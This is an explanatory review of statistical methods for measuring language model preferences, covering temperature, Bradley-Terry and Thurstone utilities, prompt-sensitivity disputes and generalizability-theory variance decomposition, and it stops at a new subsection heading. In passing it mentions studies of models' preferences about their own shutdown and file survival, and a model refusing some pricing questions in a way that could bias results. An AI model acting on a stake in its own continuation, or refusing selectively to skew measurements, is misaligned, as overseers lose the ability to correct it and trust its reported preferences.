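# Separating noise, prompt effects and context effects in studies of language model preferences

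## What is a language model's preference, and how is it measured?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People now ask these models for advice and give them work that involves choosing, so researchers have begun to study what the models tend to choose, for example, between two policies, between two job applicants, or between a stranger's life and the survival of the model's own files. The researchers borrow methods from economists, who have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and from psychometricians, who use tests to measure traits such as personality.

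A language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Its answer may also change if a word in the question changes or the options are reordered, and may shift even more if the question appears in the middle of another task. Researchers who want to report that a model prefers one thing to another therefore need to know how much of their result comes from chance, how much from the wording and how much from the context. Asking the question more times averages out chance variation, but not the effects of wording or context.

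### Why one question gets several answers

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests of models, describes the core of a model as a function that takes all the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

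There are two ways to pick. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, like rolling a loaded die, and a setting called temperature controls how heavily the die is loaded. The model first gives each token i a raw score z(i), and the probability of that token is then

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose a question asks for "A" or "B" and nothing else, and the raw score of "A" is 1 higher than that of "B". At a temperature of 1, "A" comes up 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 88 per cent of the time, and at 2 only 62 per cent. As the temperature falls towards zero, "A" comes up always, and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

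Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove randomness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gave two models identical prompts at temperature zero and still counted distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent for a small Llama model. Those were free-text answers, where one changed word makes a new output, so one-letter answers should vary less. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured differences in token probabilities between graphics chips and between batch sizes. The temperature setting has no effect on some models that reason at length before answering, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes for DeepSeek's reasoning models.

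The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change a study's conclusion. If a model gives one answer a probability of 55% and the other 45%, greedy decoding returns the first answer every time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the answers of four small open models with those of real populations, using questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering, its mean squared distance from the American average was 0.022 with sampling, about the distance between two Western countries. With greedy decoding it was 0.188, more than the distance between Iranians and Americans.

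All of that variation comes from how an answer is picked from a distribution. The distribution itself depends on the whole text the model receives, and users often see only part of it. Chat products commonly put a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules, before the user's message. Changing the system prompt, lengthening the conversation or rephrasing the question generally changes the distribution. Only answers to exactly the same text are sure to be draws from the same distribution, and drawing more answers to two different texts won't remove a difference between their distributions.

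### A preference as a regularity in choices

Researchers mostly say that a model prefers X to Y if it picks X over Y more often than not. If a model picks "a new species is discovered" over "you receive a kayak" 90 of the 100 times it is asked, it prefers the new species with a strength of 90 per cent. This definition does not imply that the model wants anything or has any experience. Ye and colleagues similarly treat psychological traits in general as patterns in a model's responses, and leave open whether any inner state lies behind the patterns.

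Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to models. It defines a model's stated preference as its answer to a general or abstract prompt, and its revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions in concrete cases. Most of the studies discussed below rely on stated preferences because they are easy to collect.

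The thin definition does not specify whether a regularity has to hold across repeats of one prompt, rewordings of it, or all the situations in which people use the model.

### From choices to scores

An elicitation is a procedure that turns prompts into a ranking. Several later teams have copied the pattern set by *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety.

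Measurement begins with a list of outcomes that the model has to choose between. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 of them, each a short sentence. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some political (a national carbon tax) and some enormous ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). A fixed wording, or template, then presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, with a question about which state of the world the model would prefer and an instruction to reply with one letter only. Each prompt elicits one pairwise choice.

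Researchers present each pair of options in both orders because some models favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to choose between $3,000 and a kayak, ten times in each order. The model picks the money nine times when it is listed first and five times when it is listed second, so the money wins 14 of 20 choices, or 70 per cent. A model that always replied "A" would pick the money ten times in the first order and never in the second, which pools to 50 per cent, the right figure for no preference. Researchers can also account for this bias by adding a term for presentation order to the formula, as *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does. Where a developer gives outsiders access to token probabilities, researchers can read off the probabilities of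 "A" and "B" instead of repeating the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this method, under which an indifferent model with no bias towards either label gives each a probability of one half.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all pairs among 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 calls to the model. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so comparing each pair ten times would take over a million calls. Mazeika and colleagues therefore sampled pairs. They began with a random selection in which each outcome appeared in the same number of pairs, fitted provisional scores, and then asked more questions about pairs with close scores and few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons for a list of 500 items.

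Counting wins would already give a ranking, but an outcome that happened to meet only weak opponents would come out too high. The usual remedy is a model from 1952, by Bradley and Terry, which gives each outcome x a utility score u(x) and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two outcomes with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring outcome has a 73 per cent chance, as in the temperature example, because the two formulas are the same when there are only two tokens. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. An outcome that wins every comparison would get an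 infinite score, so *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds a small penalty on large scores. Liusie and colleagues (2024), whose test *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) summarises, found almost no difference between Bradley-Terry and simply counting wins when all pairs were available, and a small, steady advantage for Bradley-Terry when some were missing.

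The older model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone starts from a different picture. Each outcome has a utility that wobbles from one asking to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the outcome with the higher value at that moment wins. If the wobbles are independent,

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Mazeika and colleagues use this version and let each outcome have its own variance, so that a model can be steady about a kayak and erratic about a carbon tax. With variances of 1 the two models behave much alike:

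| Gap between scores | Bradley-Terry win rate | Thurstone win rate (variances of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

In Thurstone's model, if the variance of each item's score rises from 1 to 4, a gap of 1 between the mean scores gives only a 64 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring item. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model both treat preferences as scores plus random noise. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) presents Thurstone's model as the case where the noise is normally distributed, while Gumbel-distributed noise gives the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two items.

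Either model can fail to fit, which makes it useful as a test. Suppose x beats y 73 per cent of the time and y beats z 73 per cent of the time. The scores then imply that x beats z 88 per cent of the time. If x and z come out even, no set of scores will reproduce all three results. Researchers therefore hide some of the choices, fit scores to the rest, and check how many of the hidden choices the scores predict correctly. They call the preferences "coherent" if this hit rate is high. The usual hit rate counts only which side of 50 per cent a pair falls on, so a language model that leans 51 to 49 and one that leans 99 to 1 can have the same hit rate.

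### The dispute over coherent utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used this method to study 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, running each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They found that a single utility scale fits the choices of more capable models better. Circular choices, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When asked open-ended questions without listed options, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60 per cent of the time. The team concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated exchange rates from choices over different numbers of lives, and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

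To test whether these results depended on the wording of the prompts, the study repeated the elicitation with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under several variations. It used seven languages; altered capitals, punctuation and spacing; typing errors; rephrased questions; other labels, such as Red and Blue; and long stretches of software-engineering material before the questions. The utilities from each variation correlated highly with the original ones. Randomly generated utilities provided a baseline for the correlation expected by chance.

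They also interpret the lean towards a letter as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids it to say so. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Their evidence is that averaging over the two orders, which turns such answers into 50-50, made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better across many models.

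Later work has reproduced the basic result, so the coherence is not specific to one list of outcomes or one generation of models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, though its main finding is a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used realistic tasks instead of outcomes such as kayaks and poverty rates, and also found that preferences grow stronger and more coherent with capability.

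The robustness checks are weaker than they look, however. When a list of outcomes runs from an asteroid strike to a gift of ten dollars, the correlation is high mostly because of the extremes, whose order no rewording will reverse. Outcomes in the middle can change order without lowering the correlation much. Beating a random baseline is easy for the same reason. The only surrounding task in the checks was also software engineering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the task more widely and found that the task shifts preferences far more than paraphrase, option order or temperature do.

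The sceptical literature already included *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Respondents choose from four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of twelve earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger's team tried, three of them versions of GPT, never gave a usable answer, and 76 per cent of the most compliant model's answers were usable. In 95 of a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion.

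Rewording the question in ten nearly identical ways also moved GPT-3.5's position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website. When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post, instead of a multiple-choice answer, responses to about one in three propositions changed from mostly agree to mostly disagree, and none changed the other way. They advised researchers to make claims about a model in a stated setting instead of global claims.

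These models all date from 2023, and larger ones have since become steadier, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. It is still relevant that both models in the paraphrase test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the compass test, partly because David Rozado similarly found that a model's political lean keeps its direction from one questionnaire to the next.

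The most direct challenge to the utility findings came from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). It tested five leading models on 180 opinion questions from surveys in 15 countries, changing only whether the answer options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model replied by number or in full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more, on average, than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, the models rated cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for a short justification before the rating changed the result significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, in one case by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

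Khan and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, at temperature 1, whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another, using the countries from the exchange-rate study. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, they got a hierarchy of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. They conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

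That last step goes beyond what the experiment shows. If GPT-4o had been indifferent in the sense of the $3,000 and the car, the swapped orders would have cancelled out and the forced scale would have come out flat, at least with enough repeats (there were three), but it did not. Mazeika and colleagues also noted that the model may deny any such ranking if asked outright. The forced hierarchy and the universal "No preference" are both regularities in choices, so both count as preferences on the thin definition. Which one is relevant depends on the use, since software that must put patients in order cannot decline to rank them, while an assistant in conversation can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) keeps both kinds of information by letting models answer "Equal" or "Depends", leaving those answers out of the ranking and reporting their frequency separately.

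The size of the gaps between outcomes explains much of the remaining conflict. If a change of wording shifts the score difference between two outcomes by 0.3, a gap of 3 shrinks only slightly, and the win rate falls from 95 to 94 per cent. With a gap of 0.2, the same shift lowers the win rate from 55 to 48 per cent and reverses the preference. A list of 500 very different outcomes consists mostly of pairs with large gaps, so preferences over it will look coherent and robust. Comparisons between lives in different countries, or between agreeing and disagreeing with a debatable proposition, are closer to the small-gap case, and these are the ones that attract press coverage. Separate tests are needed to show whether a single ordering fits at all, even for the wide list.

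Small shifts would do little harm if every wording and setting had an equal claim to be the right one, since researchers could simply average over them. But an average needs weights. If p(c) is the chance that a model picks x over y in setting c, the overall preference is

P = Σ w(c) · p(c)

where the weights w(c) add up to 1 and reflect how much each setting counts. Imagine a model that picks x 80 per cent of the time when it gets the bare question and 30 per cent of the time while it writes a news article. With equal weights it prefers x, 55 to 45. Give the article nine tenths of the weight and it prefers y, 65 to 35. A newspaper that drafts its copy with the model cares about the second figure; a laboratory that compares two versions of its own model may want only the bare question, because it is the same for both. Neither has made a statistical mistake, and more data will not bring them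 together. So every study has a question to answer before it fits a single score: a preference averaged over which prompts, and for whom?

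## How is the variance in preference scores split into its sources?

Averaging preference scores over prompts hides how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt. To measure this variation, researchers write each score as a sum of parts, one for each factor that could have affected it, and estimate how much each part varies. The method comes from educational testing, where a mark depends on the question and the examiner as well as the pupil.

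### A score as a sum of parts

Suppose several language models score the same list of outcomes under several templates, and a researcher runs every combination more than once. The score that model m gives outcome o under template t on run r is

Y(m,o,t,r) = μ + M(m) + O(o) + T(t) + MO(m,o) + MT(m,t) + OT(o,t) + MOT(m,o,t) + e(m,o,t,r)

Here μ is the mean of all the scores. M, O and T are main effects, so T(t) is how much template t raises or lowers scores on average. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, which arise when one feature changes the effect of another. If a template raises the kayak's score by two points and lowers the carbon tax's by two, OT is +2 for the kayak and −2 for the tax. The residual e is the part of a score that varies between identical runs.

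The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The equation treats its parts as independent draws, so the covariances are zero and the variances add:

σ²(Y) = σ²(M) + σ²(O) + σ²(T) + σ²(MO) + σ²(MT) + σ²(OT) + σ²(MOT) + σ²(e)

Each term on the right is a variance component. Standard deviations do not add in this way. Two independent sources with standard deviations of 3 and 4 give a total standard deviation of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

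A template that adds two points to every outcome does not change their order, however large σ²(T) is. OT can change the ranking of one model's outcomes, because a template that shifts outcomes by different amounts can swap them. MO measures what sets one model apart from the others, and a large MOT threatens claims about that difference because it means the difference varies with the template. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses a smaller version of the equation for ratings that language models gave to words. It separates a model's habit of rating everything high or low from the word-by-model interaction, and counts only the interaction as the model's own profile.

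Fitted utility scores, such as Bradley-Terry and Thurstone scores, have no natural zero. Researchers commonly shift each template's scores to a mean of zero, which makes σ²(T) zero whatever effect the templates have. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a study of welfare-related preferences such as those about shutdown, standardised the scores from five instruments because they came in different units. This makes three of the study's variance components zero by construction, and Hung warns against reading them as evidence that models and instruments contribute nothing.

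### A worked table

Take one language model, three outcomes and three templates, with one run of each combination. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) starts with how far each mean is from the grand mean, which is 4.67 here. The three outcome means are 2.33 above, 0.67 below and 1.67 below it, and the squares of these distances add up to 8.67. Each outcome mean is the average of three scores, so the sum of squares is 3 × 8.67 = 26. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom (three means less one) gives a mean square of 13. The template means are 0.33 above, 0.33 above and 0.67 below the grand mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 0.67. The same steps give a sum of squares of 3 × 0.67 = 2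 and a mean square of 1.

The remaining variation is what the row and column means don't explain. For outcome A under template 1, adding the row and column means and subtracting the overall mean gives a predicted score of 7 + 5 − 4.67 = 7.33. The actual score is 8, so the residual is 0.67. Six of the nine cells have a residual of 0.67 and the other three have −1.33, so the squared residuals sum to 8. With (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 8 / 4 = 2.

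The mean square for outcomes contains more than differences between outcomes, because noise also pushes the means apart. On average it equals the interaction-and-error variance plus three times σ²(O), with the three coming from the number of templates. The mean square for templates has the same form, with the three coming from the number of outcomes. Solving for the components gives:

- outcome: (13 − 2) / 3 = 3.67
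- template: (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33, set to 0
- interaction with error: 2

A variance can't be negative, but an estimate of one can be, because it is a difference between two uncertain numbers. Noise with a variance of 2, averaged over three outcomes, should alone give the template means a variance of 0.67. The observed means are 5, 5 and 4, which have a variance of only 0.33, so the estimated variance of the templates' general effects is 0.33 − 0.67, or about −0.33. This means the effects are too small to detect in a table this small, and they may or may not be zero. Hung sets negative estimates to zero, identifies them, and interprets them the same way.

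The additive equation also counts a difference in spread between templates as an interaction, even when the templates order the outcomes identically. Templates 1 and 2 both order the outcomes A, B, C, and only template 3 puts C above B. Yet if we drop template 3 and repeat the calculation, the interaction component is still exactly 2, because template 1 spreads the outcomes over six points and template 2 over two. Standardising the scores within each template removes this difference, but it also removes any information about how strong the preferences are.

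### Generalizability theory and the decision study

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed this arithmetic into generalizability theory, a theory of measurement, in the 1960s and set it out in a 1972 book. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later standard text. Older test theory divides a score into a true part and a single error term, whereas generalizability theory divides the error by its facets and requires researchers to state which facets they want to generalise over. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who measure brain waves and heart rates, describes two phases. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study then uses them to project how reliable other designs would be, including ones that nobody has run.

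In the worked table the objects of measurement are the outcomes. The target is each outcome's universe score, meaning its average over all the templates that the researcher would have accepted. With n templates, the generalizability coefficient is

G(n) = σ²(O) / (σ²(O) + σ²(OT,e) / n)

where σ²(OT,e) is the interaction together with the error. One template gives 3.67 / 5.67 = 0.65, so about two thirds of the variance in a profile measured with a single template would reappear with a fresh one. Three templates give 3.67 / 4.33 = 0.85. Turning the formula round gives the number of templates for a chosen reliability, n = (2 / 3.67) × G / (1 − G), and a coefficient of 0.9 needs five.

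The formula omits the template component because, as Rocha and colleagues explain, a shift that is the same for every object cannot change their ranking. They therefore exclude it from what they call relative error. It does count toward absolute error, which matters for claims about a level, such as that a model rates its own shutdown at 3 out of 10. The corresponding ratio, the dependability coefficient, adds σ²(T) to the error. If we add ten points to every score under template 2, the generalizability coefficient for one template stays at 0.65, but the dependability coefficient drops to 0.09. The scores then rank the objects as reliably as before but are a poor guide to their levels.

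Repeated runs add another term:

G = σ²(O) / (σ²(O) + σ²(OT) / n(t) + σ²(e) / (n(t) × n(r)))

with n(t) templates and n(r) runs of each. Only the last term shrinks with more runs, so a design with one template has a ceiling of σ²(O) / (σ²(O) + σ²(OT)). Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the same ceiling for benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of others. There, more test questions cannot remove the disagreement between judges about which systems are better.

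To use this formula, a researcher needs separate values for σ²(OT) and σ²(e), which can't be estimated from the worked table. With one run per cell, a score may differ from what its row and column predict because the template shifts that outcome or because of chance. Anand notes that, in general, the noise floor can't be computed from a single-run design. If the 2 in the table is all noise, asking with a single template ten times raises the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.95. If it is all interaction, the coefficient stays at 0.65. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school lessons under several kinds of prompt, and their highest-order interaction can't be separated from noise either.

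The answers in extra runs must also be newly generated. When Anand first collected three runs per cell, the service relaying the requests returned stored answers, so 99.8 per cent of the repeats were identical copies and the residual came out as zero.

### Mixed-effects models

The ANOVA arithmetic needs a score in every cell. Hung could not score 158 of 3,000 cells, and the largest complete block that kept every outcome and instrument contained only five of the eight language models. A mixed-effects model can estimate the variance components from the cells that have scores. It is a regression that estimates some effects as separate quantities, called fixed effects, and treats others as draws from bell curves, whose variances are the components.

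No estimation method can correct for gaps that depend on the missing answers. If a language model refuses to price exactly the outcomes it would rank lowest, the remaining cells make the results look more favourable than they should. The gaps in Hung's data were concentrated in three language models, one of which refused 18 per cent of its calls.

Mixed-effects models also deal with cells of unequal quality. A simple decomposition treats the average of three answers as if it were as exact as the average of three hundred, so some sampling noise ends up in the share for prompts. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that simple decompositions are reasonably stable only if most cells have at least 20 to 30 responses and very few have fewer than 5. The regression instead pulls each cell's average towards the common mean, more strongly where there are few answers.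 In the simplest case the average keeps a weight of

σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(e) / n)

If the variance is 1 between cells and 4 within them, shrinkage leaves the estimate for a cell with 2 answers a third as far from the overall mean as the cell's raw average. For a cell with 40 answers, the estimate is 91 per cent as far.

A pairwise choice records only which option won, not a score on a scale, but its variance can still be split. By the law of total variance, the total is the average variance within settings plus the variance between the settings' averages. Take the imagined model that picked x 80 per cent of the time for the bare question and 30 per cent while writing an article. With the settings weighted equally, x wins 55 per cent overall, and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The variance within settings averages 0.185 and the variance between them is 0.0625, so the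 setting accounts for about 25 per cent of the total. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies this split to right and wrong answers, shows that it matches an ANOVA with random effects, and treats the share it attributes to prompts as an upper bound.

For fitting utilities, a logistic form is more natural. It models the log-odds of a win, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

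log-odds(x beats y under t) = u(x) − u(y) + d(x,t) − d(y,t) + b

The first two terms are the Bradley-Terry model. The constant b is the lean towards the first option, here x. The term d(x,t) is how much template t shifts the utility of x, and the regression treats these shifts as random draws. A shift common to all outcomes cancels out of the difference. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the utility gap between two outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 across templates. A preference with an average gap of 0.5 then reverses under about 12 per cent of templates.

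Each source's share of the variance depends on whether it is calculated on the log-odds scale or the 0–1 scale. On the 0–1 scale, the variance of the sampling noise changes with the probability of the choice. It is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 for a choice at 95 to 5. On the log-odds scale, the noise has a constant variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The same data can therefore give two different percentages for wording, both correct, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its scale.

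### Fixed facets, random facets and the levels sampled

A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalise, and fixed if the study contains all the levels of interest. Presentation order is fixed, because there are only two possible orders. Templates are usually random, because the researcher wants conclusions that hold beyond the ten wordings tested. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human and seven AI raters on essays by 30 students of Chinese. It treated raters and writing tasks as random, and the two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, as fixed.

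Treating the templates as fixed rather than random changes the reliability coefficient, even though the data stay the same. Suppose a company runs its software with exactly the three templates in the worked table and will never use another. The template-specific shifts will then recur every time, so the interaction variance, σ²(OT) / 3, moves from the error to the signal. If the 2 in the table were pure interaction, the coefficient for three templates would rise from 0.85 to 1. A newspaper and a laboratory can therefore calculate different reliabilities from the same table, just as they could calculate different average preferences.

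A variance share also depends on which levels the researcher included. If we remove outcome A from the worked table, the mean square for outcomes falls to 1.5, while the one for interaction and error stays at 2. The outcome component becomes negative and the coefficient drops from 0.65 to 0. The scores for B and C are unchanged, but all of the detectable differences involved A. Similarly, a list of outcomes that runs from an asteroid strike to ten dollars will give a high coefficient because the outcomes are so far apart.

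In Anand's measurements, the systems answering benchmark questions differed measurably when they ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier. Among ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent on three of four sets of questions. Reliability also depended on the choice of judges. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the ceiling on reliability with a single judge was 0.600 when Anand drew judges from a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 with the six current judges alone.

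The size of σ²(OT) also depends on which templates are used. Ten near-copies of one sentence will give a small value, and ten wordings from different authors will probably give a larger one. A finding that wording accounts for 3 per cent of the variance applies to the particular wordings tested, so readers need to see them.

### Which templates can share a facet?

Treating templates as random draws only makes sense if they come from one population. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out the conditions for studies that use language models as measuring devices. Repeated runs and prompt variants must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another would not change what the study is about. The effects must add up, with interactions between at most two factors. The random effects must be independent with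 a mean of zero. Prompt variants are exchangeable only if they all measure the same thing, so Messing varies only the surrounding wording and holds constant the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

One of Messing's tests shows how a single faulty prompt can inflate the share of variance attributed to prompts. It used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with several wordings of the instructions. Accuracy under four of the wordings ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and all terms involving the prompt made up 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70 per cent. Messing rightly excluded this wording for failing the answer-format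 condition, since a truncated answer doesn't show whether the model knew the correct one.

In preference studies, it is harder to decide which templates are equivalent. "Which would you prefer?" and "Which would be better for the world?" are both answered with a letter, but the second asks for a moral judgement. Averaging over the two mixes different quantities, and the interaction between outcome and template then includes a difference in meaning. Khan and colleagues compared a four-point scale with a five-point scale that includes "No preference". Messing's conditions would also keep these out of a single template facet, and they are better treated as two instruments. A researcher can abuse the same conditions by dropping every inconvenient template as "not equivalent" and then finding that wording hardly matters. It is safest to decide which templates are equivalent before seeing any answers.

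Messing treats items and prompt variants as random, and temperature and the choice of language model as fixed. This is because researchers pick their models on purpose, and a temperature is more like a dose than a sample. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the random part of the error, but the part due to a fixed choice remains until the researcher tries other choices. Messing therefore recommends reporting that part separately. The restriction to two-way interactions worked well enough when Messing had three language models judge the safety of chatbot answers, since the three-way interactions were detectable but tiny. It would not suit a study like Hung's, where the error term of interest is a three-way interaction between language model, instrument and outcome.

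The decision-study formula in this framework targets an average rather than a ranking. With N items, V prompt variants and R runs, and leaving out the terms for language models and temperatures, the variance of the average is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(N × V) + σ²(run)/(N × V × R)

Here the main effect of the prompt does count, and adding items does not reduce it. Messing simulated the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the scores that one language-model judge, using one prompt, gave to pairs of chatbot answers. Its coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all three judges and five prompt variants only 78 per cent of the time. More data made the interval more misleading because it narrowed around the result of one particular setup.

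Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of the mean, after division by the numbers in the formula. In the safety ratings, noise between runs was a large component for single items but contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance of the mean. Shares of the variance of single answers would be quite different, and the two kinds of share are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

A residual can also include more than noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a regression with only main effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, and cautions that its residual includes all the interactions as well as the differences between repeated answers. In a preference study that used such a regression, the interaction that reorders outcomes would be part of the residual and look like random variation.

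### Estimating the components

ANOVA solves the equations for the mean squares, which takes a few lines of arithmetic but needs complete data and can return negative numbers. Maximum likelihood searches instead for the components that make the observed scores most probable. It treats the estimated grand mean as if it were the true one, which biases variances downwards in small data sets. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary variance. Messing uses REML through lme4, a package for the statistical language R. Applied to the worked table, the three methods give:

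| Method | Outcome | Template | Interaction with error | Coefficient, one template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOVA, negative estimate set to 0 | 3.67 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.65 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.33 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| REML | 3.78 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.69 |

REML and ANOVA agree exactly on complete data if no estimate is negative. They differ here because REML sets the template component to zero and pools the small variation between templates with the error. With little data, REML can also return zeros or fail to converge, as happened with some traits in *Genetic Parameter Estimation and Breeding Value Ranking for Litter Size Traits*, a study of rabbit breeding.

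Bayesian estimation begins with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each component, and updates it with the data. The prior can rule out negative variances, and the result is a distribution for each component and for the coefficient. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* recommends this approach for small or unbalanced data. With only three outcomes and three templates, though, the estimates would depend heavily on the prior, and two researchers with different priors could report different coefficients. The rabbit study's Bayesian estimates were never zero, but their distributions were wide.

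The choice between these methods matters less than the number of levels. Brennan called the uncertainty of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel", as Li (2023) recalls in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*. Li simulated tests with 100 people and 20 items and compared four ways of estimating that uncertainty. All four worked with bell-shaped scores. With yes-or-no data, the textbook formula's estimate of the item component's standard error was more than twice the true value. Only the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the data, was accurate for every kind of data, but only when resampling people for one component and items for another.

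The standard 95 per cent interval around the worked table's coefficient of 0.65 runs from 0 to 0.99. Published estimates can be nearly as uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five language models on four safety benchmarks inside four software wrappers and found a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Its decision study projects a coefficient of 0.51 for eight wrappers and twelve benchmarks, but that projection is subject to the same uncertainty.

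Anand avoids this problem by reporting the smallest difference between two objects that a design can detect, 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance). This needs only the error components, which are usually estimated from far more data than the variance between objects. In Anand's data, the bootstrap interval extended about 7 per cent either way for the detectable difference, compared with more than 100 per cent for the variance between systems. In the worked table with three templates, the relative error variance is 2/3, so the detectable difference is 2.3 points. At that level, A can be distinguished from B and C, but B can't be distinguished from C. However, the error estimate has only four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier should be 2.78 instead of 1.96. This raises the detectable difference to 3.2 points, and only A and C, which are four points apart, can be distinguished.

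## How much of the variation is sampling noise, and how many repeats are enough?

Sampling noise is the variation that remains when the model and the exact prompt stay the same. In the equation for a score, it is the residual e if the study repeated each prompt. A researcher can always reduce its effect by averaging over more repeats. Repeats need no new templates, so it is easy to collect far more of them than a study can use.

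### The variance of an average

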